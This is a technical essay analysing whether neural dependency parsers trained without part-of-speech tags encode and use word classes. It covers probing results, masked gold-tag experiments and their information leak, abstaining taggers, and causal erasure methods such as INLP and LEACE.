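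It is unknown whether the 2021 parsers would show such a gap. For Vietnamese, Anderson and Gómez-Rodríguez report a LAS of only 58.4 for a parser without tags, while the tagging head tagged 83.4% of words correctly. The head must therefore often have correctly tagged words that the parser attached or labelled wrongly. It could still have relied on relations, because a wrong governor lowers the LAS even if the relation is right, and a parser that mistakes an object for an obl still treats the word as a noun.

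### Distinctions a parser can do without

Some distinctions between word classes make almost no difference to the tree. The subject is a proper noun in "Mary slept" and a common noun in "children slept", but the trees are identical. Training on trees therefore does little to make a parser distinguish such classes. Zhou and colleagues call pairs of classes like these "syntax-insensitive" and pairs like noun and verb "syntax-sensitive".

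They measured the difference on one of their Chinese test sets, using their joint model. The table compares words that the model tagged correctly with words of the same class that it mistagged. The Chinese word "de" (的) has two tags because it can correspond to "of", as in "the area of the land", or to "that", as in "the method that he proposed".

| Correct tag | Tag from the model | UAS | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
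| Proper noun | Proper noun | 91.73 | 86.96 |
| Proper noun | Noun | 86.39 | 83.67 |
| Adjective | Adjective | 95.40 | 94.33 |
| Adjective | Noun | 92.82 | 14.92 |
| "de" as "of" | "de" as "of" | 96.75 | 95.91 |
| "de" as "of" | "de" as "that" | 92.06 | 26.56 |
| "de" as "that" | "de" as "that" | 94.28 | 92.39 |
| "de" as "that" | "de" as "of" | 96.88 | 22.22 |

Mistaking a proper noun for a common noun is associated with a drop of 3.3 points in LAS. Mistaking an adjective for a noun is associated with a drop of 79.4 points in LAS but only 2.6 in UAS, so the model still usually finds the right governor but gives the link the wrong relation. This is expected in UD, where the relation depends on word class. An adjective that modifies a noun is an amod, while a noun in the same position is an nmod or a compound. According to Zhou and colleagues, confusing nouns with verbs, or verbs with adverbs,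 lowers both scores.

These figures don't show that the wrong tags caused the wrong links. One misreading of a word can produce both errors, and words that are hard to tag may also be hard to parse. Even the 3.3 points may therefore overestimate the effect of wrong tags on parsing.

Joint training gives more direct evidence about proper nouns. Compared with a separate tagger and parser, the joint model tagged proper nouns 0.6 points less accurately but parsed them 1.3 points more accurately. For common nouns and verbs, both tagging and parsing improved.

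### Proper nouns, adjectives and pronouns

Taggers also often get PROPN and ADJ wrong, so the 2021 paper suggests that tagging errors on these classes may especially harm parsers. Zhou and colleagues' results make that unlikely for PROPN. They fit the paper's other suggestion, that parsers hardly need the class. The parser's head loses 32.7 points on PROPN, probably because nothing in the parser's training rewarded distinguishing it from other classes.

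Adjectives need a different explanation, since a parser that can't tell them from nouns will get many relations wrong. Part of the explanation may be that adjectives are used in two ways. In "the happy child", "happy" is an amod, and that relation indicates its class. In "the child is happy", UD makes "happy" the root of the sentence, as it would a verb or a noun. One in five adjectives in English PUD has a relation other than amod. In Chinese, where predicative adjectives have their own tag, Zhou and colleagues report that confusing them with verbs hardly affects parsing. Tagging verbs as adjectives is also among the ordinary tagger's five most frequent errors in Korean and Vietnamese. The parser may therefore recognise adjectives before a noun quite well but not those used as predicates. Scoring amod words separately would test this.

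The same reasoning explains some of the 23.9 points lost on pronouns. Like proper nouns, pronouns fill the same positions as common nouns. The subjects in English PUD include 733 common nouns, 538 pronouns and 319 proper nouns, so knowing that a word is a subject does little to identify which of the three it is. Possessives such as "her" are easier to identify in English because they have their own relation subtype, nmod:poss. Without such subtypes in a parser's labels, the relation would identify only 6% of English pronouns instead of 31%.

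Pronouns aren't fully interchangeable with nouns. "The" and "old" attach readily to "child" but hardly ever to "she", so the distinction is somewhat useful for parsing. Pronouns are also few and frequent, so the word vector alone should usually identify them. If a head misses many pronouns, either the parser must have made the word's identity hard to recover from its hidden states, or the head must have had too little training to recover it.

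Annotation could account for another part of the loss. According to UD's guidelines for DET, as reproduced in *Determinant*, the border between pronouns and determiners isn't always clear, and annotators may fix a word's tag in a dictionary, based on how the word typically behaves, instead of deciding by context. A word like "this" could then keep the tag DET even where it stands alone as a subject. Working notes from Universal Dependencies discuss a related problem with possessors, which may have the tag PRON, DET, NOUN or ADJ and which treebanks may attach as det or nmod. In such cases the tree is a poor guide to the tag. This would also lower the parser's score on DET, which has the largest loss of the nine tags that relations identify well.

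The tagging head's errors would show which explanation matters most. If it mostly mixes up pronouns with nouns and proper nouns, parsing probably doesn't require the distinction, but if it mixes them up mostly with determiners, the annotation is more likely to be the cause. Scores for each language would also help, because the published F1 pools all 11 treebanks, and one or two of them could account for much of the loss.

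### Word classes fade in the higher layers

A parser can also have information about a word class and lose it on the way to the tree. Blevins and colleagues show this most clearly, because their English parser received gold tags as part of its input. They trained a separate classifier on each of its four BiLSTM layers to predict the word's tag, the label of the smallest phrase containing the word, and the labels of the next two phrases up. In this table of accuracies, lookup means choosing the most common answer for each word:

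| Source of the prediction | Tag | Smallest phrase | Second phrase | Third phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 88.0 | 81.9 | 54.2 | 45.1 |
| Input vectors | 99.9 | 86.8 | 57.2 | 46.5 |
| Layer 1 | 99.6 | 91.8 | 75.4 | 59.1 |
| Layer 2 | 98.5 | 93.5 | 79.2 | 66.6 |
| Layer 3 | 94.3 | 93.8 | 80.9 | 68.3 |
| Layer 4 | 89.6 | 93.5 | 82.5 | 71.8 |

The classifier predicted almost every tag correctly from the input, but at the fourth layer it got one word in ten wrong and was barely better than lookup. Over the same layers, the larger phrases and dependency links became steadily easier to predict. Another classifier took the vectors of two words and predicted whether a link joined them. Its accuracy was 68% from the input and 95% from the top layer.

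The parser started with information about practically all word classes, so the 89.6% tagging accuracy from its top layer reflects how much of that information it kept rather than how much it learned. The top layer of the translation network in the same study gave 92.0%, even though that network never received a tag. The networks differ in size and training data, so the comparison is loose.

### Agreement and objects

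De Lhoneux, Stymne and Nivre (2019), in *What Should/Do/Can LSTMs Learn When Parsing Auxiliary Verb Constructions?*, found a similar loss in a parser that received no tags. They trained a transition-based parser on UD treebanks in Catalan, Croatian, Dutch and Finnish, froze it, and trained classifiers with one hidden layer to predict each verb's agreement and transitivity. Agreement is the person and number marked on the verb, such as third person singular. Transitivity here means whether the verb has an object in that sentence.

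They probed the word vector, the character vector and the BiLSTM's hidden state. As a negative check, they also probed the hidden state of the nearest punctuation mark attached to the verb. If a classifier could read the verb's properties from a comma, the BiLSTM would be spreading them over the whole neighbourhood, and finding them at the verb would mean little. These are the average accuracies for verbs that stand without an auxiliary:

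| Vector given to the classifier | Agreement | Transitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer for verbs) | 69.6 | 61.8 |
| Verb's word vector | 76.6 | 74.4 |
| Verb's character vector | 96.5 | 72.5 |
| Verb's hidden state | 83.4 | 84.2 |
| None (most common answer for punctuation) | 70.5 | 61.9 |
| Punctuation mark's hidden state | 70.2 | 66.9 |

Verb endings mark agreement, so the tagging head can predict it almost perfectly from the character vector, but does about 13 points worse from the hidden state. Transitivity is easier to predict from the hidden state than from the character vector, because a verb's spelling is a poor guide to whether it has an object in a particular sentence, and the BiLSTM has to infer this from context. The vectors for punctuation marks contain no information about agreement and only a little about transitivity, so the information is concentrated at the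 verb.

De Lhoneux and colleagues suggest that agreement helps the parser find possible links between words, which the BiLSTM then records. Once the subject has been found, the verb's person and number are less useful to the parser. Information about word classes may be lost in the same way. A parser might use the fact that a word is an adjective to label it as an amod, then keep only what the label requires. This would explain why the classes closely tied to a relation are best preserved.

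The same experiments show that it matters which word is probed, as well as which layer. In "she has eaten", agreement is marked on "has", but UD makes "eaten" the governor. Classifiers probing the main verb in such constructions predicted agreement with 71.5% accuracy, no better than the 71.8% baseline. Using the auxiliary's character vector raised accuracy to 96.7%. Probing only the main verb would therefore suggest, wrongly, that the parser does not represent agreement in these sentences.

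### Choosing a layer and reading a low score

The head in the 2021 study probably read the top BiLSTM layer, where Blevins and colleagues' parser had lost the most information about tags. The reported 87.7% may therefore understate how much information about word classes the parsers' earlier layers contained. It is hard to say by how much, because Blevins and colleagues' parser started with gold tags and could only lose accuracy, while a parser without tags first has to infer word classes from spelling and context. Such a parser's tagging accuracy might rise in the first layer or two and then fall, as it did in their language model, which peaked at 93.6% in its second layer and ended at 91.7%.

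Training the same head on the input vectors and on each of the three BiLSTM layers would distinguish cases that look the same when only the last layer is tested. If a tag is easy to read from the input vectors but hard to read from the last layer, the parser has lost information about it along the way. If accuracy rises from layer to layer, as it did for transitivity, the parser infers the class from context. If accuracy is low everywhere, the network may not encode the tag, or the head may have had too little training. Pronouns are the most useful test. If parsers lose the class because it isn't needed to build the tree, the head should identify pronouns easily from the input vectors and less accurately towards the last layer. If one epoch of training was too short, the head should also do poorly on the input vectors.

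## Giving the parser only the tags it lacks

If parsers already infer the easy word classes, nearly all the benefit of gold tags should come from the few words that taggers get wrong. Anderson and Gómez-Rodríguez tested this in the second experiment of their 2021 paper. For each of the 11 treebanks, they trained six parsers that differed only in their tag input, and they tested each parser with the same kind of input it was trained on. Three of the inputs had some tags replaced with a placeholder called a mask.

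Suppose the ordinary tagger mistakes the second "can" in "Mary can open the can" for an auxiliary, while the parser's tagging head gets both that word and "Mary" wrong. The six inputs would look like this, with a dash for a mask:

| Input | Mary | can | open | the | can | Mean LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tags | | | | | | 77.52 |
| Predicted tags | PROPN | AUX | VERB | DET | AUX | 77.72 |
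| Gold tags only where the tagger erred | – | – | – | – | NOUN | 79.95 |
| Gold tags only where the parser's head erred | PROPN | – | – | – | NOUN | 79.80 |
| Predicted tags with the errors masked | PROPN | AUX | VERB | DET | – | 79.61 |
| All gold tags | PROPN | AUX | VERB | DET | NOUN | 81.79 |

A full set of gold tags raises LAS from 77.52 to 81.79, a gain of 4.27 points. Supplying gold tags only for the roughly 5% of words that the tagger gets wrong (the hard tags) raises it by 2.43 points, compared with 2.09 for the other 95% (the easy tags). On average, a hard tag therefore raises LAS about 20 times as much as an easy one, which supports the claim in the paper's title, *What Taggers Fail to Learn, Parsers Need the Most*.

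But the easy tags aren't redundant. If they were, giving the parser only those tags would improve it very little, and giving it only the hard tags would produce nearly all of the 4.27-point gain. Instead, the two separate gains add up to 4.52 points, slightly more than the gain from the full set.

### What is left of the claim that parsers already know the easy tags

One defence of the claim is that a word can be easy for a tagger but hard for a parser. From the error comparison, the parsers' tagging heads are roughly estimated to have mistagged 13,000 words that the taggers got right, about 8% of the total. Correct tags on those words would give the parser information it lacks.

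That can't be the whole explanation. A parser given gold tags only where the tagging head on a frozen parser had erred scored 79.80, and one given all gold tags scored 81.79. The extra tags added 1.99 points, even though they were all on words whose class the head had read correctly from the frozen parser's hidden states. So a parser can benefit from being given a word class that a probe can already recover from a parser trained without tags.

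The experiment rules out the simple claim that a recoverable word class is as good as a supplied one, but it can't distinguish between the possible reasons. The parser may favour the right class only weakly. It may also identify the class too late, since the tagging head probably read the top BiLSTM layer, while a tag in the input is available from the first layer on.

It is also unclear how much of the gain from the hard tags comes from correcting relation labels rather than governors, because the paper reports only LAS. The hard tags cover 5.9% of words in the average treebank and fix 2.43 words in every 100. If all the improvement fell on the hard words, about two in five of them would have to go from wrong to right. That is possible, because the right tag can correct a word's relation without changing its governor.

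### Checking the inferences treebank by treebank

The averages hide large differences between languages:

| Language | No tags | Predicted | Gold where tagger erred | Gold where parser's head erred | Predicted, errors masked | All gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 83.29 | 82.87 | 84.17 | 84.06 | 84.45 | 84.73 |
| Basque | 81.12 | 81.14 | 82.33 | 82.62 | 83.13 | 84.45 |
| Finnish | 85.96 | 86.04 | 86.88 | 87.09 | 87.61 | 88.80 |
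| Indonesian | 79.04 | 78.95 | 82.20 | 82.69 | 81.08 | 82.95 |
| Irish | 76.13 | 76.57 | 76.62 | 76.65 | 77.46 | 77.90 |
| Japanese | 93.15 | 92.72 | 94.41 | 94.38 | 94.39 | 95.30 |
| Korean | 85.40 | 85.86 | 87.53 | 87.82 | 87.44 | 88.52 |
| Tamil | 65.61 | 64.50 | 70.24 | 66.67 | 66.01 | 71.95 |
| Turkish | 66.67 | 67.68 | 67.62 | 67.66 | 67.84 | 68.86 |
| Vietnamese | 58.43 | 60.09 | 65.42 | 66.75 | 65.18 | 70.87 |
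| Wolof | 77.87 | 78.49 | 82.03 | 81.39 | 81.11 | 85.41 |

Anderson and Gómez-Rodríguez note that gold tags for the tagger's errors help 0.15 points more than gold tags for the parser's errors, even though the parser's tagging head makes more than twice as many errors. They infer that the words both systems mistag matter more than the words only the parser mistags. But the 0.15-point difference comes entirely from Tamil, where gold tags for the tagger's errors help 3.57 points more. Without Tamil, gold tags for the parser's errors help 0.19 points more on average, and they help more in seven of the 11 treebanks.

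Tamil is also the smallest treebank, where 3.57 points is about 71 words. The benefit from gold tags in Tamil also varies between studies. In the 2021 study, gold tags raised LAS by 6.3 points over no tags. Another 2021 paper, *A Falta de Pan, Buenas Son Tortas* (Anderson, Dehouck and Gómez-Rodríguez), reports a rise of 10.5 points on the same treebank (from 63.85 to 74.31), with a slightly different training split and without pre-trained word vectors.

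A weaker form of the inference still holds. Outside Tamil, giving the parser about twice as many gold tags improves parsing by only 0.19 points more, so each additional tag can't help much.

The paper also calls the improvement over predicted tags universal. Turkish is a narrow exception, at 67.62 and 67.66 with the two sets of gold tags against 67.68 with predicted tags. The difference is far too small to matter, but the claim as written is wrong. (Masking the tagger's errors does beat predicted tags in every treebank, though by only 0.16 points in Turkish.)

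The easy tags help slightly less when the parser also has the hard tags, adding 1.84 points with them and 2.09 points without them. This is evidence against the inference that a parser needs the full set of easy tags to make full use of the hard ones, because the easy tags should then help more when the hard ones are present.

The hard tags' overall lead over the easy ones depends on a few languages. Vietnamese, Wolof and Tamil account for 59% of the hard tags' total gain. The median gain per treebank is 1.26 points from the hard tags and 1.65 from the easy tags, and the easy tags help more in five of the 11 treebanks. Per tag, however, the hard ones still help far more in every treebank.

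### The mask gives away part of the answer

The experimenters chose which words to mask by comparing the tagger's output with the gold tags, so the mask positions leak information about the correct tags. A real system could not place these masks on new text, which has no gold tags.

When the tagger's errors are masked in the input, a mask on the second "can" means that the tagger got it wrong. The obvious choice was AUX, so NOUN is the only serious candidate left, and the parser can infer the tag without receiving it. Information also leaks when only the hard words carry tags, because a mask on the first "can" means that the tagger was right about it. A parser that could reproduce the tagger's choices exactly could recover every gold tag in the sentence from this second input.

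This can be put precisely. Let S be the sentence, t the gold tags and m the pattern of errors that decides the masks:

mᵢ = 1 if the tagger's tag for word i differs from tᵢ, and 0 otherwise

Anyone who has the sentence, the tagger and the gold tags can work out m, so H(m | S, t) = 0 and

I(m; t | S) = H(m | S) − H(m | S, t) = H(m | S)

Any information the masks add to the sentence is therefore about the gold tags. With errors on 5% of words, they add at most 0.29 bits per word. This maximum is comparable to the uncertainty about tags that remains when only fastText vectors are used, which was 0.19 to 0.60 bits in the six languages measured earlier.

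The mask provides useful information even to a parser that can't infer the tag, because mistagged words are often hard to parse, as Zhou and colleagues found.

The leak probably inflates the gains from both the hard and the easy tags. Adding the two gains would then count it twice, which could be why they sum to more than 4.27. But the excess is only 0.25 points, and in five treebanks the difference has the opposite sign, so this is weak evidence.

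### Errors in training and errors at test time

A parser that takes tags as input needs them for its training sentences too. A tagger makes fewer mistakes on sentences it has trained on, so if the same tagger supplies the tags for training and testing, hard tags and masked errors will be rarer in training than at test time. The usual remedy is jackknifing, in which the researcher splits the training data into parts and tags each part with a tagger trained on the others.

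The 2021 paper doesn't mention jackknifing. If it wasn't used, the predicted tags would have been more accurate in training than at test time, and the parser would have learned to rely on them too much. That would lower the score for predicted tags and inflate the 1.89-point gain from masking the errors.

An extreme case gives some idea of the size of the effect. Agić and Schluter (2017), in *How (not) to train a dependency parser*, tested older parsers on predicted tags in 26 languages. Parsers trained on gold tags averaged 79.7 UAS, and parsers trained on jackknifed tags averaged 80.8. (They picked the best number of parts for each language, so the second figure is somewhat flattering.)

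### Taggers that abstain

Anderson and Gómez-Rodríguez draw a practical proposal from the masked errors. A tagger could give a tag when it is confident and nothing when it isn't, which would spare the parser the errors. Their 79.61 LAS is what a tagger would achieve if it always knew when it was wrong, with the leak included. A real tagger can only go by its own probabilities:

output the most likely tag if its probability is at least τ, otherwise output a mask

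This is called selective prediction. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) describes it as a trade-off between coverage, the share of cases the system answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold τ removes errors but also discards correct tags.

Dey, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Conformal prediction for text infilling and part-of-speech prediction*, report figures that can be used to estimate the tradeoff. Their taggers return a set of tags for each word, with a threshold set on held-out sentences so that the set contains the correct tag for a chosen share of words. On the Brown Corpus of English, which has 190 tags, their BiLSTM tagger was 95.4% accurate when it had to give one tag. When the chosen share was 99%, it gave several tags to 15.7% of words, and 99.4% of its single tags were correct.

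If this tagger abstained whenever it would have given several tags, its errors would fall from 4.6% of words to about 0.5%, a reduction of nearly nine in ten. But it would also drop correct tags on about 11.5% of words, almost three for every error caught, whereas the 2021 experiment masked only the errors. Since easy tags turned out to help somewhat, losing so many correct tags could cancel much of the benefit, especially because they would be the ones the tagger was least sure of. A better tagger would lose fewer. Dey and colleagues' BERT-based tagger was 97.9% accurate and gave several tags to only 3.3% of words, although abstaining on those would catch only a little over half of its errors.

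Taggers have long been able to pass on several tags instead of abstaining. *CLARE*, a report on a rule-based language system, describes a method that de Marcken published in 1990, in which the tagger passes on its best tag and any others whose scores are within a set distance of the best score. In *TnT*, Brants (2000) divided the probability of the best tag by that of the second best and treated the best tag as unreliable if the ratio was low. The tagger could then output more than one tag. Some parsers with hand-written grammars still use this idea. *We can still parse using syntactic rules* (2026) describes one that takes weighted alternative tags and can drop those below a cutoff, and *DPH Parser* likewise requires a tagger that supplies probabilities.

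Heid, Wever and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Reliable Part-of-Speech Tagging of Historical Corpora through Set-Valued Prediction*, treat abstaining as the extreme case, in which the tagger returns every tag in the tag set. They choose the number of tags by weighing the chance of including the correct one against the size of the set. For the k most likely of K tags, the expected value is

(p₁ + … + pₖ) × (1 − ((k − 1) / (K − 1))^β)

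where β sets how quickly larger sets lose value. Suppose β is 1 and a tagger with 17 tags gives the second "can" a probability of 0.55 for AUX, 0.43 for NOUN and 0.02 for VERB. One tag is worth 0.55, two are worth 0.98 × 15/16 ≈ 0.92, and three are worth 1 × 14/16 ≈ 0.88. The tagger would return AUX and NOUN. A parser could use this pair to rule out the other 15 tags, which a mask wouldn't allow.

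No one seems to have published a test of an abstaining tagger with a neural dependency parser. The closest follow-up is the simulation by Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues, which used no masks. On their four treebanks of about 9,000 to 14,000 trees, a graph-based parser scored 77.66 LAS without tags, 79.44 with tags at 97.5% accuracy and 80.96 with gold tags. Correcting the last 2.5% of tags therefore brought 1.52 points of the 3.30-point gain from gold tags. This result doesn't rely on a leak, but each correction also removes a misleading tag, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from having the right tag and how much from losing the wrong one.

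Results from a neighbouring task suggest that the gains may be modest. *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition* (2026) tested systems that find names in text and let them abstain when their confidence fell below a threshold chosen on separate data. F1 mostly rose by 1 to 6 points on a scale of 100, but one system whose confidence scores had been very inaccurate gained 13 and 14 points on two datasets.

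### A fairer version of the experiment

The leak would matter much less if masks were placed at random during training. A researcher could train one parser with gold tags, hiding a random share of them in each sentence and varying that share from none to all. *Many Languages, One Parser* (2016) describes a parser that randomly loses tag vectors during training so that it can cope with wrong or missing tags. A parser trained this way cannot learn that a mask means a hard word, and the tagger's errors on the training data no longer matter. The researcher could then test the same parser on every pattern of masks without retraining it for each one.

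The comparisons would then be:

| Tags at test time | Compared with | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Gold tags on the tagger's errors | Gold tags on equally many random words | Measure how much more a hard tag is worth |
| Gold tags on all words except the tagger's errors | Gold tags on all words except equally many random ones | Measure the cost of lacking the hard tags |
| Gold tags only where the parser's head was right | No tags | Test whether recoverable word classes help as input |
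| Gold tags on the words the tagger is least sure of | Gold tags on equally many random words | Value hard tags with masks that don't depend on the gold tags |

The random words should include the same proportions of nouns, adjectives and other classes as the words the tagger gets wrong. Otherwise, a difference could arise just because some classes matter more for parsing.

The abstaining tagger requires its own parser, trained on jackknifed tags with the least confident ones masked. These masks can be used in training because they are computed from the sentence alone, so they add no information about the gold tags. The main baseline would be a parser given all the predicted tags. A second parser, given predicted tags with the same number masked at random, would test whether it matters which words have their tags masked.

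Each comparison needs several random seeds, but the paper mentions only one parser for each input. Smith and colleagues trained each of their parsers three times and averaged the five best epochs of each run. Judging differences like 0.15 or 0.19 points requires at least something similar, with new random masks for each seed. Reporting UAS alongside LAS would show whether a gain comes from better links or better labels.

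## Whether the parser uses the word-class information it contains

Gold tags in the input improve a parser, so parsers can make use of word classes that someone supplies. It is a separate matter whether a parser trained without tags relies on the classes it has inferred by itself. Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- **Readable:** a tagging head can predict a word's tag from the parser's hidden state.
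- **Learned:** training on trees made tags easier to read than they are in an untrained copy of the parser.
- **Used:** the parser would choose different governors or relations without this information.

The 2021 probe tests only whether word-class tags can be predicted from the frozen parser's representations. A comparison with an untrained network would test whether the parser learned this information during training. Neither test can show that the parser uses the information, because the tagging head replaces the scorer that makes the parser's decisions.

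A parser's hidden states may contain information that its scorer cannot use. With the 2021 settings, the scorer receives each hidden state through four projections, two that produce 100 numbers each and two that produce 50 each. If each projection has one layer and the hidden state holds 400 numbers, the scorer's output can depend on at most 300 independent directions, where a direction is a fixed weighted sum of the 400 numbers. At least 100 independent directions then have no effect on the scorer, but a tagging head can still use them.

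### Readable properties that a task cannot use

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode properties that are useless for their task. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained BiLSTMs on sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with any decision. They trained the same networks on equally many ordinary pairs, froze them all, and trained probes to tell past from present. They then did the same for the number (singular or plural) of subjects and objects. These are the probes' accuracies for one type of BiLSTM, where guessing would give 50%:

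| Property | Ordinary training pairs | Pairs that all share one value | Pairs that all share one value, no pre-trained word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.8 |

The probes did almost equally well whether or not the property could help with the task. Much of their accuracy came from the pre-trained word vectors, which the 2021 parsers also had. But even without those vectors, the probes did better than guessing.

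In a simpler experiment, the networks compared the first letters of two strings, and Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe still detected the "c" well above chance. The probe did worse on smaller networks, which were just as good at the task, so spare capacity may be one reason networks keep information they don't need.

Parsing differs from these tasks because relation labels depend on word class, so information about word class is useful to a parser. The results therefore suggest only that a probe's accuracy can't show whether parsers use word classes, not that parsers ignore them. The closest parallel to these tasks is the proper noun, a class that parsers hardly need. The tagging heads still recognised many proper nouns, but the fastText vectors alone might account for that.

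### Removing the information and watching the decisions

A direct test of use is to remove the information and see whether the network's decisions get worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They removed one property at a time from the vectors of BERT's last layer and let its unchanged output layer predict the word at each position. Any change to the vectors might lower accuracy, so as a control they also removed equally many random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. (The words were visible in the input, which is why the figure is so high.)

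| Property | Probe's accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 coarse word classes | 92.34 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| 45 fine word classes | 89.50 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Dependency relations | 76.00 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 |

Removing the directions that encode coarse word classes lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 4, so BERT's predictions depended on something in the word-class directions. Phrase starts could also be predicted from BERT's representations more accurately than 59%, the score from always giving the more common answer, but removing them did not lower BERT's accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer.

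The drop in accuracy also varied by word class. When they hid each word from BERT, removing the coarse classes lowered accuracy on determiners from 82.3% to 16.6%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. BERT often predicted content words in place of function words, such as "final" instead of "a".

In the random control, removing 585 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors was enough to ruin many predictions. An eraser that removes that many directions therefore can't isolate the effect of word classes.

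### How to erase a linear property

Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*. It has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier with weights W to predict the tag from the hidden state h.
2. Remove every direction that the classifier reads, by multiplying each hidden state by P = I − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺W. The classifier's scores no longer depend on the word, because WPh = 0.
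3. Train a new classifier on the projected states and repeat, until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common tag.

Here I is the identity matrix and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse, which stands in for the ordinary inverse where none exists.

Suppose hidden states have only two numbers, and a treebank has two nouns and two verbs:

| Word | Original state | After one round of INLP | After LEACE |
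|---|---|---|---|
| Noun A | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 1) |
| Noun B | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, −1) |
| Verb A | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| Verb B | (−2, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, −1) |

The linear classifier that separates the classes by the widest margin subtracts the second number from the first and predicts "noun" if the result is positive. INLP removes that difference, which replaces both numbers with their average. But nouns still have a higher average than verbs, and a new classifier that predicts "noun" when the average is above 1 gets three of the four words right. A second round removes the one remaining direction and turns every state into (0, 0), which erases all other information along with the tags.

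The last column shows a more economical method. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers are reduced to guessing exactly when every class has the same mean hidden state. It also gives the smallest change (in mean squared distance) that achieves this, in a single formula:

r(h) = h − M⁺ Q M (h − μ)

where μ is the mean hidden state. M rescales the states so that they vary equally in all directions, Q picks out the directions in which the rescaled class means differ, and M⁺ undoes the rescaling. With only two classes, the formula reduces to

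r(h) = h − δ · δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

where δ is the difference between the class means and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. In the example, δ = (2, 0), μ = (0, 0), and Σ has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The formula replaces the first number with the second. Nouns and verbs then occupy the same two points, and the distinction between A and B survives.

Mean projection is a simpler alternative that removes the differences between class means without rescaling first. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection made it about as hard for linear classifiers to recover the class as 35 rounds of INLP did, and changed the rest of the vectors less.

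With 17 tags, LEACE removes at most 16 directions, whereas INLP can remove 17 in every round. *LEACE* removed 17 directions to erase 18 tags from BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 directions and still left the tags partly readable.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran Elazar and colleagues' experiment with all three methods. The table shows BERT's accuracy in predicting words, which started at 94.12%:

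| Method | Without coarse classes | Random control | Without fine classes | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 72.95 | 90.21 | 14.60 | 4.86 |
| Mean projection | 86.87 | 94.05 | 65.39 | 93.85 |
| LEACE | 90.18 | 93.95 | 70.96 | 94.01 |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the fine word classes, so that comparison is not evidence that BERT uses them. With the two newer methods, removing either the fine or the coarse classes did more damage than removing random directions. BERT does seem to depend on word classes, but removing the coarse ones lowers its score by only 4 to 7 points, instead of the original 32.

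The layer where the information seems to matter most also depends on the erasure method. In BERT, *LEACE* reports that erasing word classes has the largest effect at layer 11, while INLP's largest effect was at layer 6.

### The same test on a parser

No one appears to have published an erasure test of word classes on a dependency parser. It would be cheap, because it doesn't require training a new parser:

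```
train a parser without tags and freeze all of it, including the biaffine scorer
collect the BiLSTM's hidden states for the training sentences, with gold UPOS tags
fit the LEACE eraser r on these states and tags

for each test sentence:
    parse from h                                   (normal LAS)
    parse from r(h)                                (LAS without tags)
    parse from h minus equally many random directions   (control LAS)

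effect of erasing tags = control LAS − LAS without tags
```

The scorer must stay unchanged, since a retrained one could learn to work around the missing information. The control needs many random draws of directions. Each draw should also change the hidden states by as much as the tag directions do, because tag directions probably account for much more of the variation in those states than random ones. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, used such a control when they steered language models from one answer to another. On Llama 3.1 8B, their extracted directions worked in 56% of cases and random ones of equal length in 0.14%.

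The researcher also has to check that the erasure worked. If it did, a new linear head trained on r(h) should do hardly better than always guessing NOUN. For frozen networks, *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) instead proposes applying a probe trained on the original states and checking whether it now gives every tag the same probability. The paper's reason for not retraining the probe is that the frozen network can't adapt to the altered states either.

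Erasing one class at a time would be more informative than erasing all 17 tags at once. Removing the distinction between proper and common nouns should barely lower parsing accuracy, while removing the distinction between adjectives and nouns should lower LAS much more than UAS.

Erasing tags from the top layer tests only whether the scorer needs them there, since the BiLSTM may already have used them in earlier layers. Erasing tags from a lower layer alone may not keep them out of later layers, which can restore them from context. After Elazar and colleagues removed the coarse word classes from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal.

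*LEACE* deals with this by erasing at every layer in order, fitting each eraser to states that the previous erasures have changed. In the language model LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions had no visible effect. An older eraser, which ignores correlations within the hidden states, raised the loss to 3.24. Damage from a crude eraser can therefore look like reliance on word classes. A parser with three BiLSTM layers would need only three erasers.

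### When tags and relations overlap

A large drop in LAS would still be ambiguous, because many relations imply a tag. Suppose the first number in a hidden state is +1 for determiners and −1 for other words, and the second is +1 for words attached as det and −1 for the rest. Half of the words are determiners, and the two numbers agree on 90% of words in each class. A scorer that looks only at the second number makes no use of the tag. LEACE nevertheless changes both:

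(h₁, h₂) → (0, h₂ − 0.8h₁)

For the 90% of words on which the two numbers agree, the second number shrinks from ±1 to ±0.2. Its sign is still right, but a little noise could now produce wrong relations. If the numbers always agreed, LEACE would erase both completely. LAS would fall in either case, even though the scorer never used the tag.

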